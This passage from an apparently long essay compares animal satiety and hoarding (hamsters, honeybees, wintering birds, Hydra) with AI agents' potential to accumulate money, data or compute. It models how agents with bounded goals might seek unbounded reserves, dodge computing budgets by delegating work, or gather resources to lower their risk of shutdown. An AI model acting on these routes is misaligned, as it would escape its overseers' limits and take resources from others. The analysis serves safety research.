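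So acquisition can continue when eating doesn't increase, though hoarding may still have a limit of its own. Wood (1996), in *Caloric density affects food hoarding and intake by Siberian hamsters*, tested this by changing the energy content of the food. Hamsters hoarded less when the pellets were richer, more when they were diluted by 25%, and still more when they were diluted by 50%. They evidently responded to the energy in the food as well as the number of pellets.

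The adjustments were imprecise, and hoarding tended to rise when body mass fell. Hamsters seem to treat their fat and their hoard as two parts of one energy store. They also hoard more after researchers surgically remove some of their fat, which supports this interpretation. The hoard therefore depends on the state of the body, even though it is outside the body and the stomach doesn't limit its size.

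Other rodents hoard less consistently. *An effort toward molecular biology of food deprivation induced food hoarding* reports that male mice responded very differently to the same food deprivation, with some storing much more food than others. This variation is hard to reconcile with a precise set point for stored food, unless the set point differs a great deal between individuals.

Hoarding also weakens the second step of Pihlakas's argument, that going past the optimum harms the need in question. Eating twice its usual meal may make a hamster ill, but storing twice as much food protects it better against hunger. Some of the extra food may rot or attract thieves, which makes it less useful but does not leave the hamster less well fed. In Wood's experiments, hamsters collected less when they had richer food. Full homeostasis would also require them to get rid of food when the hoard was too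 large. The experiments did not test for that, since they changed the pellets rather than adding to the hoard.

### Honeybees and empty comb

The size of a honeybee colony's wax comb limits how much honey the colony can store. Rinderer and Baxter (1978) found that colonies hoarded more when they had more empty comb. Rinderer later found that the smell of empty comb increases hoarding, so spare comb increases the bees' drive to fill it as well as giving them room to store more.

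Full comb slows a colony's foraging. Foragers returning with nectar wait longer for another bee to take it from them, and a well-supplied colony visits only the richest flowers. This is rather like a full stomach reducing appetite. Unlike an animal with a full stomach, though, a colony can add storage by building more comb.

*Collective control of the timing and type of comb construction* (Pratt, 2004) describes experiments on what starts and stops comb building. In the first, Pratt gave a colony plenty of sugar solution and room to build, but regularly replaced its filling comb with empty comb. The bees built nothing until he let the comb fill up. In the second, he kept a colony's comb full but gave it no nectar or sugar, and the bees didn't build until he fed them. Building therefore requires both a shortage of storage space and a supply of food.

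Bees follow a different rule for when to stop building comb. Once the first colony was building, Pratt gave it empty comb again, and the bees kept building even though they had plenty of room. The second colony stopped building two days after he cut off its food, even though its comb was still full. The bees stopped because their supply had ended, and neither experiment gave any sign that having enough storage was sufficient to stop them.

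Honeybees need at least 6.25 kg of honey to make a kilogram of comb, and they can't eat the wax later if they run short. A mature colony has about 1.2 kg of comb, which takes 7.5 kg of honey to make, an eighth of what a typical colony in a temperate climate consumes in a year. In one population in New York State, 71% of colonies died in their first winter.

But a lack of space can be worse than an excess of comb. Nectar arrives in bursts, and one colony that Pratt followed made half of its season's 55 kg weight gain on just 13 of 150 days. In his mathematical model of a colony's first season, the best policy in most conditions was to build new comb as soon as the existing comb passed a fairly low level of fullness, often while it still had room for several kilograms of honey. Large stores let a colony raise young in the coldest part of winter, collect more nectar in spring and produce more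 new colonies, so bees that behaved as though they already had enough would leave fewer descendants.

A honeybee colony keeps its store of pollen, which it feeds to its young, near a set point. Foragers bring in more pollen when stores are low and less when they are high. When experimenters raised or lowered the stores, colonies returned them to the earlier level within 16 days. Colonies accumulate honey, however, as long as supplies and space allow, which would be hard to predict from how they treat pollen.

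In an experiment that Pratt describes, Kolmes found that colonies deprived of comb built more and spent less time grooming and standing still, but no less time on other tasks. A colony with idle workers can therefore increase its storage without neglecting its young, whereas Pihlakas expects competing objectives to keep an agent from putting too much into any one of them.

The end of the flowering season and the size of the nest cavity eventually limit how much honey a wild colony stores. Beekeepers remove the second limit by adding boxes to the hive, and then take the extra honey. An AI agent that stores data or money may have no comparable storage limit unless someone sets one. Setting one could be simple, since an administrator can give a program a fixed storage quota, which the program can't get around unless it has permission to change the quota or store data elsewhere.

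### How much money people want

People respond to hunger much as hamsters do. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues report that people don't typically overeat after going without food, but they buy more groceries the longer it has been since their last meal. They keep the surplus in freezers and pantries.

Money removes most of the remaining limits. It doesn't rot, takes up almost no space and can buy nearly anything, so having plenty of food is no reason to stop earning. The richest people own millions of times as much as the poorest but can't eat even ten times as much, so differences in gut capacity can't explain the range in wealth. People can also foresee future needs, which gives them a reason to keep earning when every present need is met.

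Most people nevertheless appear to want a limited amount of money. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked people how much they would want in an ideal life, and only a minority wanted as much as possible.

Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what people would do. Nobody had to work, take a risk or deprive anyone else to get the money, and someone who names a sum today may want more after receiving it. Modesty may also have influenced the answers. But the largest amount was available on the same terms, and most people didn't choose it. The result counts against the view that human wants are always unlimited, and the stomach's capacity can't explain why people wanted no more money. They may have a rough idea of the life they want and what it costs.

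A minority that never stops acquiring may still have a large effect on the total. If nine people stop earning at a comfortable amount and the tenth never stops, the tenth may eventually own more than the others combined. Similarly, even if a developer shows that nearly all copies of an AI agent stop at their targets, the few that don't could still acquire most of the resources.

Status is harder to limit than money because it depends on what other people have. Someone who wants to be the richest person in town has a clear end point, but the amount needed to reach it rises whenever a rival gets richer. Two people with this goal can each keep the other from ever having enough. The goal of outperforming a competitor could have the same effect on AI agents, even if their designers wrote bounded objectives.

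### Variables that keep a body alive

Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities that must stay within limits if an organism is to survive, such as body temperature and blood sugar. When one moves too far outside its limits, the body fails, including the mechanism that regulates that variable. An AI agent's regulated variable can be any stored number. Suppose an agent has a target of 100 paperclips and its score is the negative square of its distance from that target. If it makes 5,000, its score is about −24 million, but the agent runs as well as before.

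Drinking far too much water dilutes the sodium in the blood and can make the brain swell, whatever the drinker believes about the right amount. By contrast, if an AI agent's score falls when it makes too many paperclips, the extra paperclips count as harm only because a designer wrote the scoring formula that way, and anyone who can edit the formula can remove the harm.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related point in his critique of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He argued that an organism has needs because it must keep acting to exist, and that a machine, which exists even when it is switched off, has only the purposes people give it.

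Ezequiel Di Paolo's work on artificial homeostats illustrates how hard this gap is to close. He simulated robots whose artificial neurons had a preferred range of activity. When a neuron's activity left that range, its connections changed until the activity returned. After he swapped a robot's left and right sensors, these changes eventually let it approach a light again. The robot adapted to a disturbance much as an animal might, but Di Paolo had chosen the range, and the robot was in no danger when a neuron left it.

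López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, draw the same distinction between a thermostat, whose purpose comes from its user or designer, and an organism, whose parts help maintain the whole they depend on. They caution that this one difference doesn't cleanly separate every organism from every possible machine. A machine could be built to be more like an organism in this respect.

Some researchers are trying to give artificial agents bodies whose condition affects what the agents can do. A robot's battery runs down and its electronics fail when they overheat, so its charge and temperature have physical consequences that don't depend on a reward formula. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) calls a body vulnerable when its state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state. In one of the paper's simulations, running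 low on energy makes it harder to get more, as it does for an animal. Two agents move around a field collecting food, and an agent whose energy falls below a threshold can no longer move, so it slowly starves unless its partner brings it food.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can matter to a machine the way food matters to an animal. It helps less with making an agent moderate, because a vulnerable battery limits only charging. A hungry lion hunts to fill its stomach, so a full stomach gives it a reason to stop hunting. Making paperclips doesn't charge a robot's battery, so a full charge gives the robot no reason to stop and lets it make more.

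Vulnerability also gives the agent a reason to protect itself. If its ability to act depends on electricity, it benefits from a spare battery, then a generator, then control of the power supply. Pihlakas concedes that such guarantees against future risks can be unbounded. An agent that loses nothing when it shuts down has less reason to acquire them, although they may still help it complete its task. In this respect, an AI agent could be easier to limit than an animal because it has no body that can die.

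Having needs of its own also does not make an agent considerate of others' needs. In Yoshida and Man's simplest experiment, one agent controlled the food and could either eat or pass some to a partner that had no other source. When the agent's reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed any food, even when it could observe that the partner was hungry. It shared regularly only when the researchers chose to add half of the partner's drive to its own, so that the partner's hunger lowered its reward.

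## Metabolic cost and the price of holding more

Small birds in winter carry less fat than their bodies could hold. More fat would help a bird survive a week of snow, but carrying it takes energy, and beyond a certain point the extra fat makes the bird more likely to die. A full stomach doesn't explain the limit, because a bird can eat again an hour later. An AI agent that holds extra money, data or computing power may face no comparable disadvantage.

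### Why small birds stay lean

*Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* (Lima, 1986) explains a wintering bird's weight as a trade-off between starvation and predation. A fat bird can survive longer when snow or ice covers its food. But a heavier body needs more food, so the bird spends more time feeding where predators can reach it, and it escapes more slowly when one attacks. *Non-lethal effects of predation in birds* (Cresswell, 2008) cites experiments with model predators in which fatter blackcaps and robins performed much worse in escape flights.

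*The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off on the relationship between ambient temperature* gives a formula for an animal's total risk of death:

μ = φ·S(τ) + ρ·α·β

The death rate, μ, has a starvation part and a predation part. Interruptions to feeding, such as storms, occur at rate φ. The animal's reserves last for a time τ, and S(τ) is the probability that an interruption lasts longer than that. In the predation part, ρ is the share of time the animal spends feeding, α is the rate of attacks while it feeds, and β is the probability that an attack kills it.

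Extra fat increases τ, which lowers the risk of starvation. But it raises the risk of predation if the animal has to feed for longer or escapes more slowly. The best reserve is where the next gram would add as much predation risk as it would remove starvation risk.

Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, built a computer model in which an animal decides at each step whether to forage or rest. A foraging animal finds food 40% of the time and runs a small risk of attack, while a resting one is safe but finds nothing. The chance of foraging for ten steps in a row without finding food is therefore about 0.6%, and for twenty steps it is about 0.004%. Once an animal has enough fat to survive a long run without food, more fat does little more to prevent starvation. The danger from predators keeps rising as fat increases, and an attack is three times as likely to kill an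 animal with full reserves as one with none. In the main version of the model, the best policy was to forage when reserves were at 19 units of energy or fewer and to rest when they were higher.

When Higginson and colleagues removed the risk of predation from their model, the best reserve became very large, so in the model that risk was the main limit on reserve size.

Starvation caused far fewer deaths than predators did, but it still strongly influenced how much fat the animals should carry. It was rare because the animals held reserves against it, so the number of deaths alone understates its importance.

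The model also helps explain why the body responds more strongly to falling leptin than to rising leptin. The risk of starvation rises steeply as fat reserves drop below the best level, while the risk of predation rises slowly as they grow above it. Natural selection therefore acts much more strongly against animals that are a little too thin than those that are a little too fat.

### Tests with hawks and ducks

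Pesticides killed many of Britain's sparrowhawks in the 1960s, and the population recovered after the government restricted the chemicals. Sparrowhawks are the main predators of great tits, so this gave ornithologists a natural experiment. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, found that the weight of British great tits changed with the number of hawks, falling as the hawks returned.

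Gosler and colleagues concluded that individual birds had adjusted their own weight, not that hawks had produced this result by catching the heaviest tits. A great tit's set point therefore depends partly on current danger. The bird has evolved a way to respond to the risk of carrying fat, as well as a target weight that suited its ancestors.

*Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* reports that other researchers have linked falling winter fat in shorebirds and forest birds to the recovery of birds of prey. But a much larger set of records suggests that hawks explain only a small part of the weight loss in tits. In *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, Furness and Robinson (2018) analysed more than 900,000 captures of great tits, blue tits and coal tits between 1965 and 2017, and found that the midwinter weight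 of all three species fell by roughly 0.1% a year.

Furness and Robinson put temperature and hawk numbers on a common scale to compare their effects. Both had a statistically significant association with lower weight, but the coefficient for temperature was about 24 times as large. They also note that hawk numbers levelled off in the 1990s, and that hawks hunt all year whereas the tits lost weight only in winter. Warmer winters make starvation less likely, and so do garden bird feeders, which they suggest as another possible cause. The records therefore fit the trade-off, but most of the change seems to have come from a smaller risk of starvation.

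Experiments can separate the effect of predators from that of the weather. In Zimmer, Boos and colleagues (2011), *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks*, the experimenters drove a radio-controlled car at captive ducks until the birds took off. Common teal chased twice a day for a week lost an average of 45 g, and those chased four times a day lost 57 g, compared with 19 g for undisturbed teal. Tufted ducks lost 117 g when chased four times a day and 36 g when undisturbed.

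Escape flights use energy, so exercise may account for some of the weight loss. But the chased ducks also ate less, even though they had as much food as they wanted. Birds that had only burned extra energy would normally eat more. Stress could have suppressed their appetite, but the weight loss also made escape easier, as the trade-off predicts.

Greater danger from predators can make a bird either lighter or heavier. *Experimentally induced reversal of a predator risk effect under changing environmental conditions* (MacLeod, 2015) reports that wild great tits exposed to flying model sparrowhawks lost weight in harsh midwinter conditions but gained it when the weather was milder and they had more time to feed. Cresswell describes a likely mechanism for such gains, in which a bird that has to hide from predators can't rely on being able to feed and so needs a larger reserve. The role of the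 weather is less clear, because the pattern is reversed in Furness and Robinson's statistical model, where more hawks are associated with lighter tits in warm winters and slightly heavier ones in cold winters.

*Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* applies the same reasoning to people. If fat is insurance against food shortages, someone who can't count on the next meal should have a higher set point for body fat than someone who can. An AI agent that plans ahead would have a similar reason to hoard computing time if its supply kept failing. Its operator might reduce the hoard more effectively by making the supply reliable than by making storage expensive.

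### What happened when predators stopped hunting people

John Speakman has proposed that humans lost much of their upper limit on fatness after they escaped from predators. Speakman and Elmquist (2022, *Obesity*) argue that three to four million years ago, human ancestors weighed about 25–35 kg and lived among many large predators, so fat individuals were especially vulnerable. By two million years ago, species such as *Homo erectus* were larger and lived in groups, and they began to use weapons and fire. Predators killed far fewer of them, so natural selection largely stopped removing mutations that raised the upper limit.

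These mutations then accumulated by chance. Some people inherited a limit close to the old one, while others inherited a much higher limit or hardly any. This variation had little effect on anyone's weight until food became plentiful. Speakman calls this the "drifty gene" hypothesis, in contrast to the older "thrifty gene" hypothesis that famines favoured people who stored a lot of fat.

In Speakman's account, body weight has two limits instead of a single set point. The body resists weight loss below the lower limit and gain above the upper one, but does little in between. Speakman and Elmquist note that Americans typically gain 0.3–0.5 kg over the winter holidays and don't lose it afterwards, which is hard to explain if the body defends one exact weight.

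They also cite Wang and Speakman, who examined variants in 112 genes associated with obesity and found signs of positive selection in only five, no more than in a random sample of other genes. Selection favoured leanness in some of those five. This is good evidence against the idea that famines strongly selected for obesity. It is weaker evidence that the loss of predators caused the drift, because mutations could also have accumulated if selection against extra fat had always been weak.

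Higginson and colleagues reject the idea that the two limits evolved separately. An animal can starve or be killed by a predator at any weight, so each limit should depend on both risks. If predation became rarer, both limits should rise by about the same amount. People would then be fatter in general, with a higher minimum, and the fall in predation wouldn't produce a long tail of very fat people alongside lean ones. When Higginson and colleagues let both limits drift in Speakman's genetic model, its predictions no longer matched the distribution of human body mass.

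They also argue that Speakman hasn't explained why an animal would be indifferent to its weight between the limits. Their own model produced two limits only when switching between foraging and resting was dangerous. In that case, an animal does best to keep doing what it is doing for a while, but it still has a reason to do so at every weight.

Speakman and Elmquist reply that the two limits move together because of assumptions in Higginson's model, and that they can vary independently. The limits could well do so if different genes control them. But Speakman and Elmquist don't explain why selection would leave the lower limit unchanged once a fall in predation had made a larger reserve worth having.

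In *Natural selection and human adiposity*, Wells (2023) raises a different objection, that the two-limit model ignores age, sex and bodily condition. He argues that the value of fat varies with a person's circumstances and that selection favoured a flexible response to them.

Higginson and Speakman agree that predators once made extra fat dangerous. In Higginson's model, a larger reserve becomes worth having when that danger falls. In Speakman's account, being fatter need not benefit anyone, because a restraint decays when selection no longer maintains it. An AI agent could conceivably change in either way. A capable planner would hold more as soon as doing so had few drawbacks, while a model that had learned restraint might lose it if later training no longer penalised excess.

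### How much protection is worth buying

Speakman and Elmquist compare fat to the sea walls that protect Japanese towns from tsunamis. Builders can always make a wall higher, but each extra metre costs more than the last and helps only against rarer waves. They point out that a firm upper limit on fat also requires the extra fat to do some harm, just as builders would have no reason to stop if another metre of wall cost nothing.

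An invented example shows how much depends on the price. Suppose an agent has to keep a variable within a range, such as the number of paperclips in a bin. It loses L in each period when the variable is outside the range, however far outside it is. Before starting, the agent can buy b units of protection, perhaps spare paperclips or cameras, at a price of c each. The protection lasts for the whole run. If T is the effective horizon, and p(b) is the probability of leaving the range in any one period, the agent minimises:

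c·b + T·L·p(b)

It should keep buying until the next unit would cost as much as the loss it prevents. The answer depends on how quickly protection reduces the original risk, p₀. If every unit halves the remaining risk, the best number of units is:

b* = log₂(T·L·p₀·ln 2 / c)

Protection may also pay off more slowly. If the risk is p₀/(1 + b), the first unit halves it, but the agent needs nine units to cut it to a tenth and 99 to cut it to a hundredth. The best number is then:

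b* = √(T·L·p₀/c) − 1

The table uses a loss of L = 1 and an original risk of p₀ = 0.1, or 10% per period.

| Horizon T | Price c | Units bought if each one halves the risk | Units bought if the risk is p₀/(1 + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | About 6 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 16 | About 315 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | About 16 | About 315 |

The agent never loses more than 1 in any period, so its objective is bounded. Yet the protection it buys grows without limit as the price approaches zero. An agent with a modest goal can therefore want a very large reserve without valuing it for its own sake.

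The last two rows are the same because the number of units depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the price. A price a thousand times lower has the same effect as a horizon a thousand times longer. The horizon depends on when the agent expects to stop and how far ahead it can see, but even an agent with a short horizon will acquire a lot of protection if the price is low enough.

How quickly protection works can matter as much as either of them. With a horizon of 10,000, an agent whose risk halves with every unit stops buying at about 16 units. The other agent faces the same loss, price and original risk but buys almost twenty times as much. A designer who wanted the agent to hold less could therefore look for a more effective safeguard, such as an accurate counter, which might make hundreds of spare paperclips unnecessary.

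Spending can be a misleading measure of how much an agent holds. In the slower case, with a horizon of 10, cutting the price from 0.01 to 0.00001 raises the purchase from 9 units to about 315, but the agent's total spending falls from 0.09 to about 0.003. Someone who saw only its accounts might conclude that the agent had become thriftier, even though it was keeping 35 times as many units from other people.

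The example so far assumes a one-time cost for each unit of protection, whereas a bird uses energy to carry its fat every day. Suppose each unit instead costs 0.01 per period. A longer horizon then increases the total cost of keeping a unit by the same proportion as the losses it prevents, so the best number of units doesn't depend on the horizon. The agent should hold about three units if each one halves the risk and about two in the slower case, whether it runs for ten periods or 10,000. A recurring cost therefore restrains a long-lived agent much more than a one-time cost does.

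A satisficer might stop sooner. If it accepts a 1% risk in each period, it needs four whole units when each unit halves the risk and nine in the slower case, however low the price is. But it would need more if it accepted only a 1% chance of failure over the entire run, because a longer run gives the variable more chances to leave the range.

### Who pays for an AI agent's actions

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI agent's main expenses as running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees and covering failed attempts. It reports that the MiniMax M2.5 system costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, although other agent software can be very expensive. At a dollar an hour, another minute of counting paperclips costs less than two cents.

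The expense of holding more may not affect an AI agent's decision at all. A bird that makes an unnecessary flight uses its own energy and risks being caught by a hawk. But Qu and colleagues explain that most AI agents rely on a human sponsor for their accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor receives the bill, and the agent's objective often contains no term for it.

So the price can be a dollar an hour for the sponsor and zero for the agent. At a price of zero, the formulas above have no finite answer, and a maximiser would keep adding protection until something else stopped it. A language-model agent may stop early because of its training or because it was instructed to be economical, but the sponsor's bill has no direct effect on that decision.

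A designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each action. The agent then has a reason to stop when another check would add less to its score than the penalty removes. This works only for the effects that the designer includes in the penalty. If an agent fills a shared disk or sends thousands of unwanted emails, other people bear most of the harm, and the sponsor's bill may be tiny.

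### Computing budgets

Real computing budgets do limit agents, which is a serious reply to the worry about free protection. A sponsor can set a spending limit that stops the agent even if another hour of checking would improve its score. Sponsors have good reason to do so, because Qu and colleagues note that an agent can succeed at a task and still lose money because of the computing it used.

A budget prevents a runaway but, unlike a price, gives the agent no reason to leave anything unspent. Suppose the agent in the slower case can use up to 50 units of protection for free, but no more. It uses all 50, although with a horizon of 10 it would have bought only nine at a price of 0.01 each.

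A fixed budget also becomes a weaker limit as prices fall. At a price of 0.01, a budget of 0.05 buys five units, fewer than the nine the agent would otherwise choose. At a price of 0.00001, the same budget buys 5,000 units, so it no longer limits the agent, which stops at about 315. A sponsor who cares about the size of the reserve would do better to limit the number of units directly.

Computing budgets limit how much an agent can think or write, but not how much each action affects. A short command can order one server or a thousand. Unless someone also limits purchases and permissions, an agent can do a great deal within a small computing budget, or pass computing-heavy work to another agent whose usage doesn't count against that budget.

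### Agents that fund themselves

An agent that paid its own bills would be closer to an animal in this respect. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that could earn money, pay for its own operation and continue without a human sponsor. They argue that such agents could appear soon but acknowledge that fully self-sovereign ones don't yet exist. To fund itself, an agent has to meet a break-even condition:

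E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C is the total of the listed expenses. An agent that spent too much on unnecessary checks would fail to meet the condition and eventually run out of money.

There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. That could cover the $168 it costs to run a cheap system continuously for a week at a dollar an hour, but a single week doesn't show that the earnings would last. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test using freelance projects, agents had a success rate of only 2.5%, though newer agents may do better. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent could survive in a narrow line of work without being good at freelance work in general.

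Self-funding gives an agent a reason to save as well as to economise. Its income would vary, and one bad month could shut it down, so Qu and colleagues expect such an agent to keep a reserve. In the worked example's terms, the agent now pays for what it does, but holding more money may still cost it almost nothing.

Speakman and Elmquist mention extremely obese patients who survived supervised fasts of up to 382 days on body fat that would have been dangerous to carry among predators. An agent that costs a dollar an hour needs $8,760 to run for a year without income. Money has no weight, so a balance ten times as large need not slow the agent down. Thieves or a court might take the money, but that risk would limit the reserve only if a larger balance increased it.

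Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement that could create a carrying cost. The agent keeps its own wallet and, when the balance passes a threshold, transfers part of the surplus to a wallet shared with its developer. The effect depends on whether the agent pays repeatedly on the same money. If it earned $10 a day after expenses and transferred 10% of its whole surplus every day, the surplus would level off at about $100. If it instead paid 10% of each dollar only once, the surplus would grow by $9 a day for as long as the agent kept running.

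## Mortality and the value of the future

An animal that will probably be dead in a year gains little from a reserve that would last for ten. Death therefore limits the effective horizon, T, and so limits how much protection is worth having. Software doesn't age, and some AI agents may run for a very long time, so they could have a reason for hoarding that short-lived animals lack. But an agent that can't die has less to protect itself against.

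### How death shortens the horizon

Suppose an animal survives each period with probability s and doesn't discount the future for any other reason. The present period counts fully. The next one counts only if the animal is still alive, so its weight is s, the weight of the one after that is s², and so on. The effective horizon is the sum of these weights:

T = 1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

A survival probability of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten periods, and 0.9999 gives 10,000.

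The economic version of this idea goes back to *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965). *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) explains that the risk of death and ordinary impatience affect choices in the same way in such models, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell them apart. The risk of death can also stand for any other risk that a future reward won't arrive, such as a broken promise.

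The discount factor γ in reinforcement learning has the same effect. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), the usual constant γ is equivalent to a fixed risk of death that the agent knows exactly. If an agent has both a survival probability s and a discount factor γ, each period's weight is sγ times the one before, and the horizon is 1/(1 − sγ). An agent that is certain to survive but has a γ of 0.9 has a horizon of ten periods, the same as the animal with a 10% chance of dying. A designer can therefore shorten an agent's horizon by lowering γ, without making the agent more likely to die.

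An agent may not know its own risk of death. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this uncertainty changes the shape of the discounting. The hazard rate is the risk of death per unit of time. If it is known to be k, a reward after a delay t has a weight of e^(−kt). If the agent knows only that the rate averages k, and the possible rates follow an exponential distribution, the weight is:

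1/(1 + kt)

With k at 0.1 and a delay of 100 periods, the weight is about 0.005% if the risk is known and about 9% if it is uncertain. The difference comes from the chance that the true risk is very low, in which case the agent will probably survive the delay. Survival is also evidence of a low risk, so after surviving 90 periods, the agent lowers its estimate of the hazard rate from 0.1 to 0.01. The sum of the weights has no upper limit, although it grows slowly and reaches only about 69 over the first 10,000 periods.

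Keeping an AI agent uncertain about when its operator will shut it down doesn't ensure that it plans only for the near future. A fixed end date is a firmer limit if nothing after that date counts towards the agent's score. For example, with ten steps left, the agent's horizon can't be longer than ten steps.

### Discounting in animals and people

If mortality explained how animals value the future, they would discount rewards about as steeply as their risk of death requires. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave four rhesus monkeys repeated choices between a small drink soon and a larger one up to six seconds later. They fitted a curve of the same form as Sozou's to the monkeys' choices and found k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, which means that a drink lost half its value within 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes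 in monkeys* reports that rewards typically lose half their value within one to five seconds in such experiments, whether with apes, pigeons, rats or guppies.

If death were its only reason for discounting, a monkey with an even chance of living another ten years should value a reward delayed by ten years at half as much as an immediate one. That delay is more than 100 million times as long as the one at which the monkeys in this experiment discounted a reward by half, so mortality explains almost none of their discounting.

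The experiment may also have exaggerated the monkeys' impatience. Blanchard and Hayden gave the same monkeys a foraging task in which they could stay in a "patch" and receive a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. If they left, they had to wait between 4.8 and 12.8 seconds without a drink, and then the drinks returned to full size. A monkey that discounted future rewards as steeply as the first task suggested should have stayed in the patch for a long time. All four left much earlier, close to the point that gave them the most to drink over time.

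Blanchard and Hayden suspect that animals have trouble understanding the structure of the standard choice task. But *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* found that rats also stayed too long in a patch, so some of the impatience animals show in the choice task is probably real.

Evidence on people who face different risks of death is mostly correlational. Pepper and Nettle found in 2013 that people who had lost more close friends or relatives discounted future money more steeply. The deaths may have made them expect shorter lives, but bereavement can also cause stress and financial trouble, either of which makes waiting harder.

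After childhood, people's risk of death rises with age, which should make them more impatient about delays in the distant future than about delays soon. Experiments find the opposite. Halevy's explanation is that people don't know how frail they are, so anyone who imagines surviving another ten years also imagines being healthier than average. This can cancel the effect of ageing, but that doesn't show that people reason this way.

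A short horizon also can't explain why an animal stops eating. It can limit how much food the animal stores, because it reduces the value of food kept for next year, but it doesn't reduce the value of food available now. A lion that has just killed a zebra stops eating because it is full. It may have years left to live, and if it were about to die, it would have even less reason to leave meat for later.

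### Organisms that do not age

*Hydra* are freshwater relatives of jellyfish, a few millimetres long, that constantly replace their cells. They let us test what happens when an animal doesn't age, meaning its risk of death doesn't rise and its fertility doesn't fall as it gets older.

According to Archer and Hosken in *Evolution*, Martínez followed *Hydra* for four years and reported in 1998 that their death rate stayed low and constant. Four years might have been too short to detect ageing, so Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues, in *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra* (2015), observed 2,256 animals in 12 groups, some of them more than 40 years old. In ten of the groups, about one animal in 167 died each year, whatever its age.

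These *Hydra* still died. According to MPIDR, the Max Planck institute where some of the researchers worked, most of the deaths were laboratory accidents. With a constant risk of 1 in 167 per year, the effective horizon is 167 years, and about 5% of the animals would be alive after 500 years. Scientific American reported an earlier estimate by Jones and colleagues that 5% would survive for 1,400 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 467 per year. The estimates differ by nearly a factor of three, but both give a finite horizon.

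Even a *Hydra* with more than a century left to live stops eating when it has had enough. *Evolutionary origins of appetite*, from the German research centre CRC 1182, reports that recently fed animals responded less to food for up to eight hours, opening their mouths slowly or not at all. Feeding also reduces the movement that may help *Hydra* find food. In *Phototaxis is a satiety-dependent behavioral sequence in Hydra vulgaris* (Kim, Badhiwala and colleagues, 2024), animals that had gone two weeks without food consistently moved towards a light within eight hours, while most of those fed two days earlier wandered or hardly moved. The fed animals turned towards the light just as often and their steps were just as long, but they took fewer steps.

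*Hydra* therefore have a working satiety signal even though they don't age. But they are a poor guide to how a long-lived agent that plans would behave. Wild *Hydra* may survive for only weeks because of predators, disease and food shortages, according to a science blog at the University of Waikato. Natural selection shaped their appetite under those conditions, and they kept that inherited appetite when moved to a safe laboratory. There is also no sign that a *Hydra* can work out what it might need in 50 years.

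*Deficient autophagy in epithelial stem cells drives aging* compares two closely related strains of another species, *Hydra oligactis*, after a move to water at 10°C. One strain was healthy and still reproducing by budding after 300 days. Most animals in the other developed testes, then aged irreversibly and within a month lost the ability to regrow missing parts. *A dynamic architecture of life* describes the accompanying decline in cell replacement as a loss of homeostasis. At least in these animals, ageing weakens the body's regulation, so it can hardly be the source of that regulation.

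Ageing is also hard to find in many plants. *Horizons in the evolution of aging* reports that about 93% of flowering plants show no signs of it, although researchers may have missed ageing that begins very late. Some plants also grow as clones. An aspen's roots can send up genetically identical trunks for thousands of years, long after the first trunk has died. Its leaves still keep their water within a range by closing their pores in dry conditions, but the clone has no set point for how much land it covers and keeps spreading where it finds light and space.

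### Why mortal agents protect themselves

Death reduces the value of distant rewards, but it also gives an agent a reason to stay alive. Suppose an agent gains one unit of value in every period it survives, so its expected total equals its expected lifespan, T. Reducing its risk of death from 10% to 9.9% per period adds about 0.1 to that total, while reducing the risk from 1% to 0.9% adds about 11. The same 0.1-percentage-point reduction is worth roughly a hundred times more to the longer-lived agent because it has more future value to lose.

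A safeguard that makes an agent safer also lengthens its horizon, which makes the next safeguard more worthwhile, but only if the agent can affect its own risk. If a program will end on Friday whatever it does, the deadline shortens its horizon without giving it any reason to add a safeguard.

Birds limit how much fat they carry in winter because carrying more is dangerous. An AI agent might be able to reduce its risk of shutdown by gathering resources without facing a comparable danger. In that case, making the agent mortal could increase the resources it seeks.

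### A proposal for mortal, caring agents

Some researchers nevertheless want to build agents that can die. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that such agents would adapt better to new situations and could come to care for others. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio is one of the co-authors. Their argument runs as follows:

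1. An embodied agent is part of its environment, so events there can damage its sensors, its moving parts or the program that chooses its actions.
2. Some damage is final. A terminal state is one in which the agent can no longer act or recover, and the agent drifts towards such states unless it works against the drift.
3. To avoid them for a long time, the agent needs control over what happens next. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this empowerment, meaning the agent's ability to influence the variety of future states.
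4. Other agents affect which futures remain possible, so keeping a reliable partner able to act can protect the agent's own options.
5. The agent can come to treat partners it coordinates with as part of itself, and so look after them.

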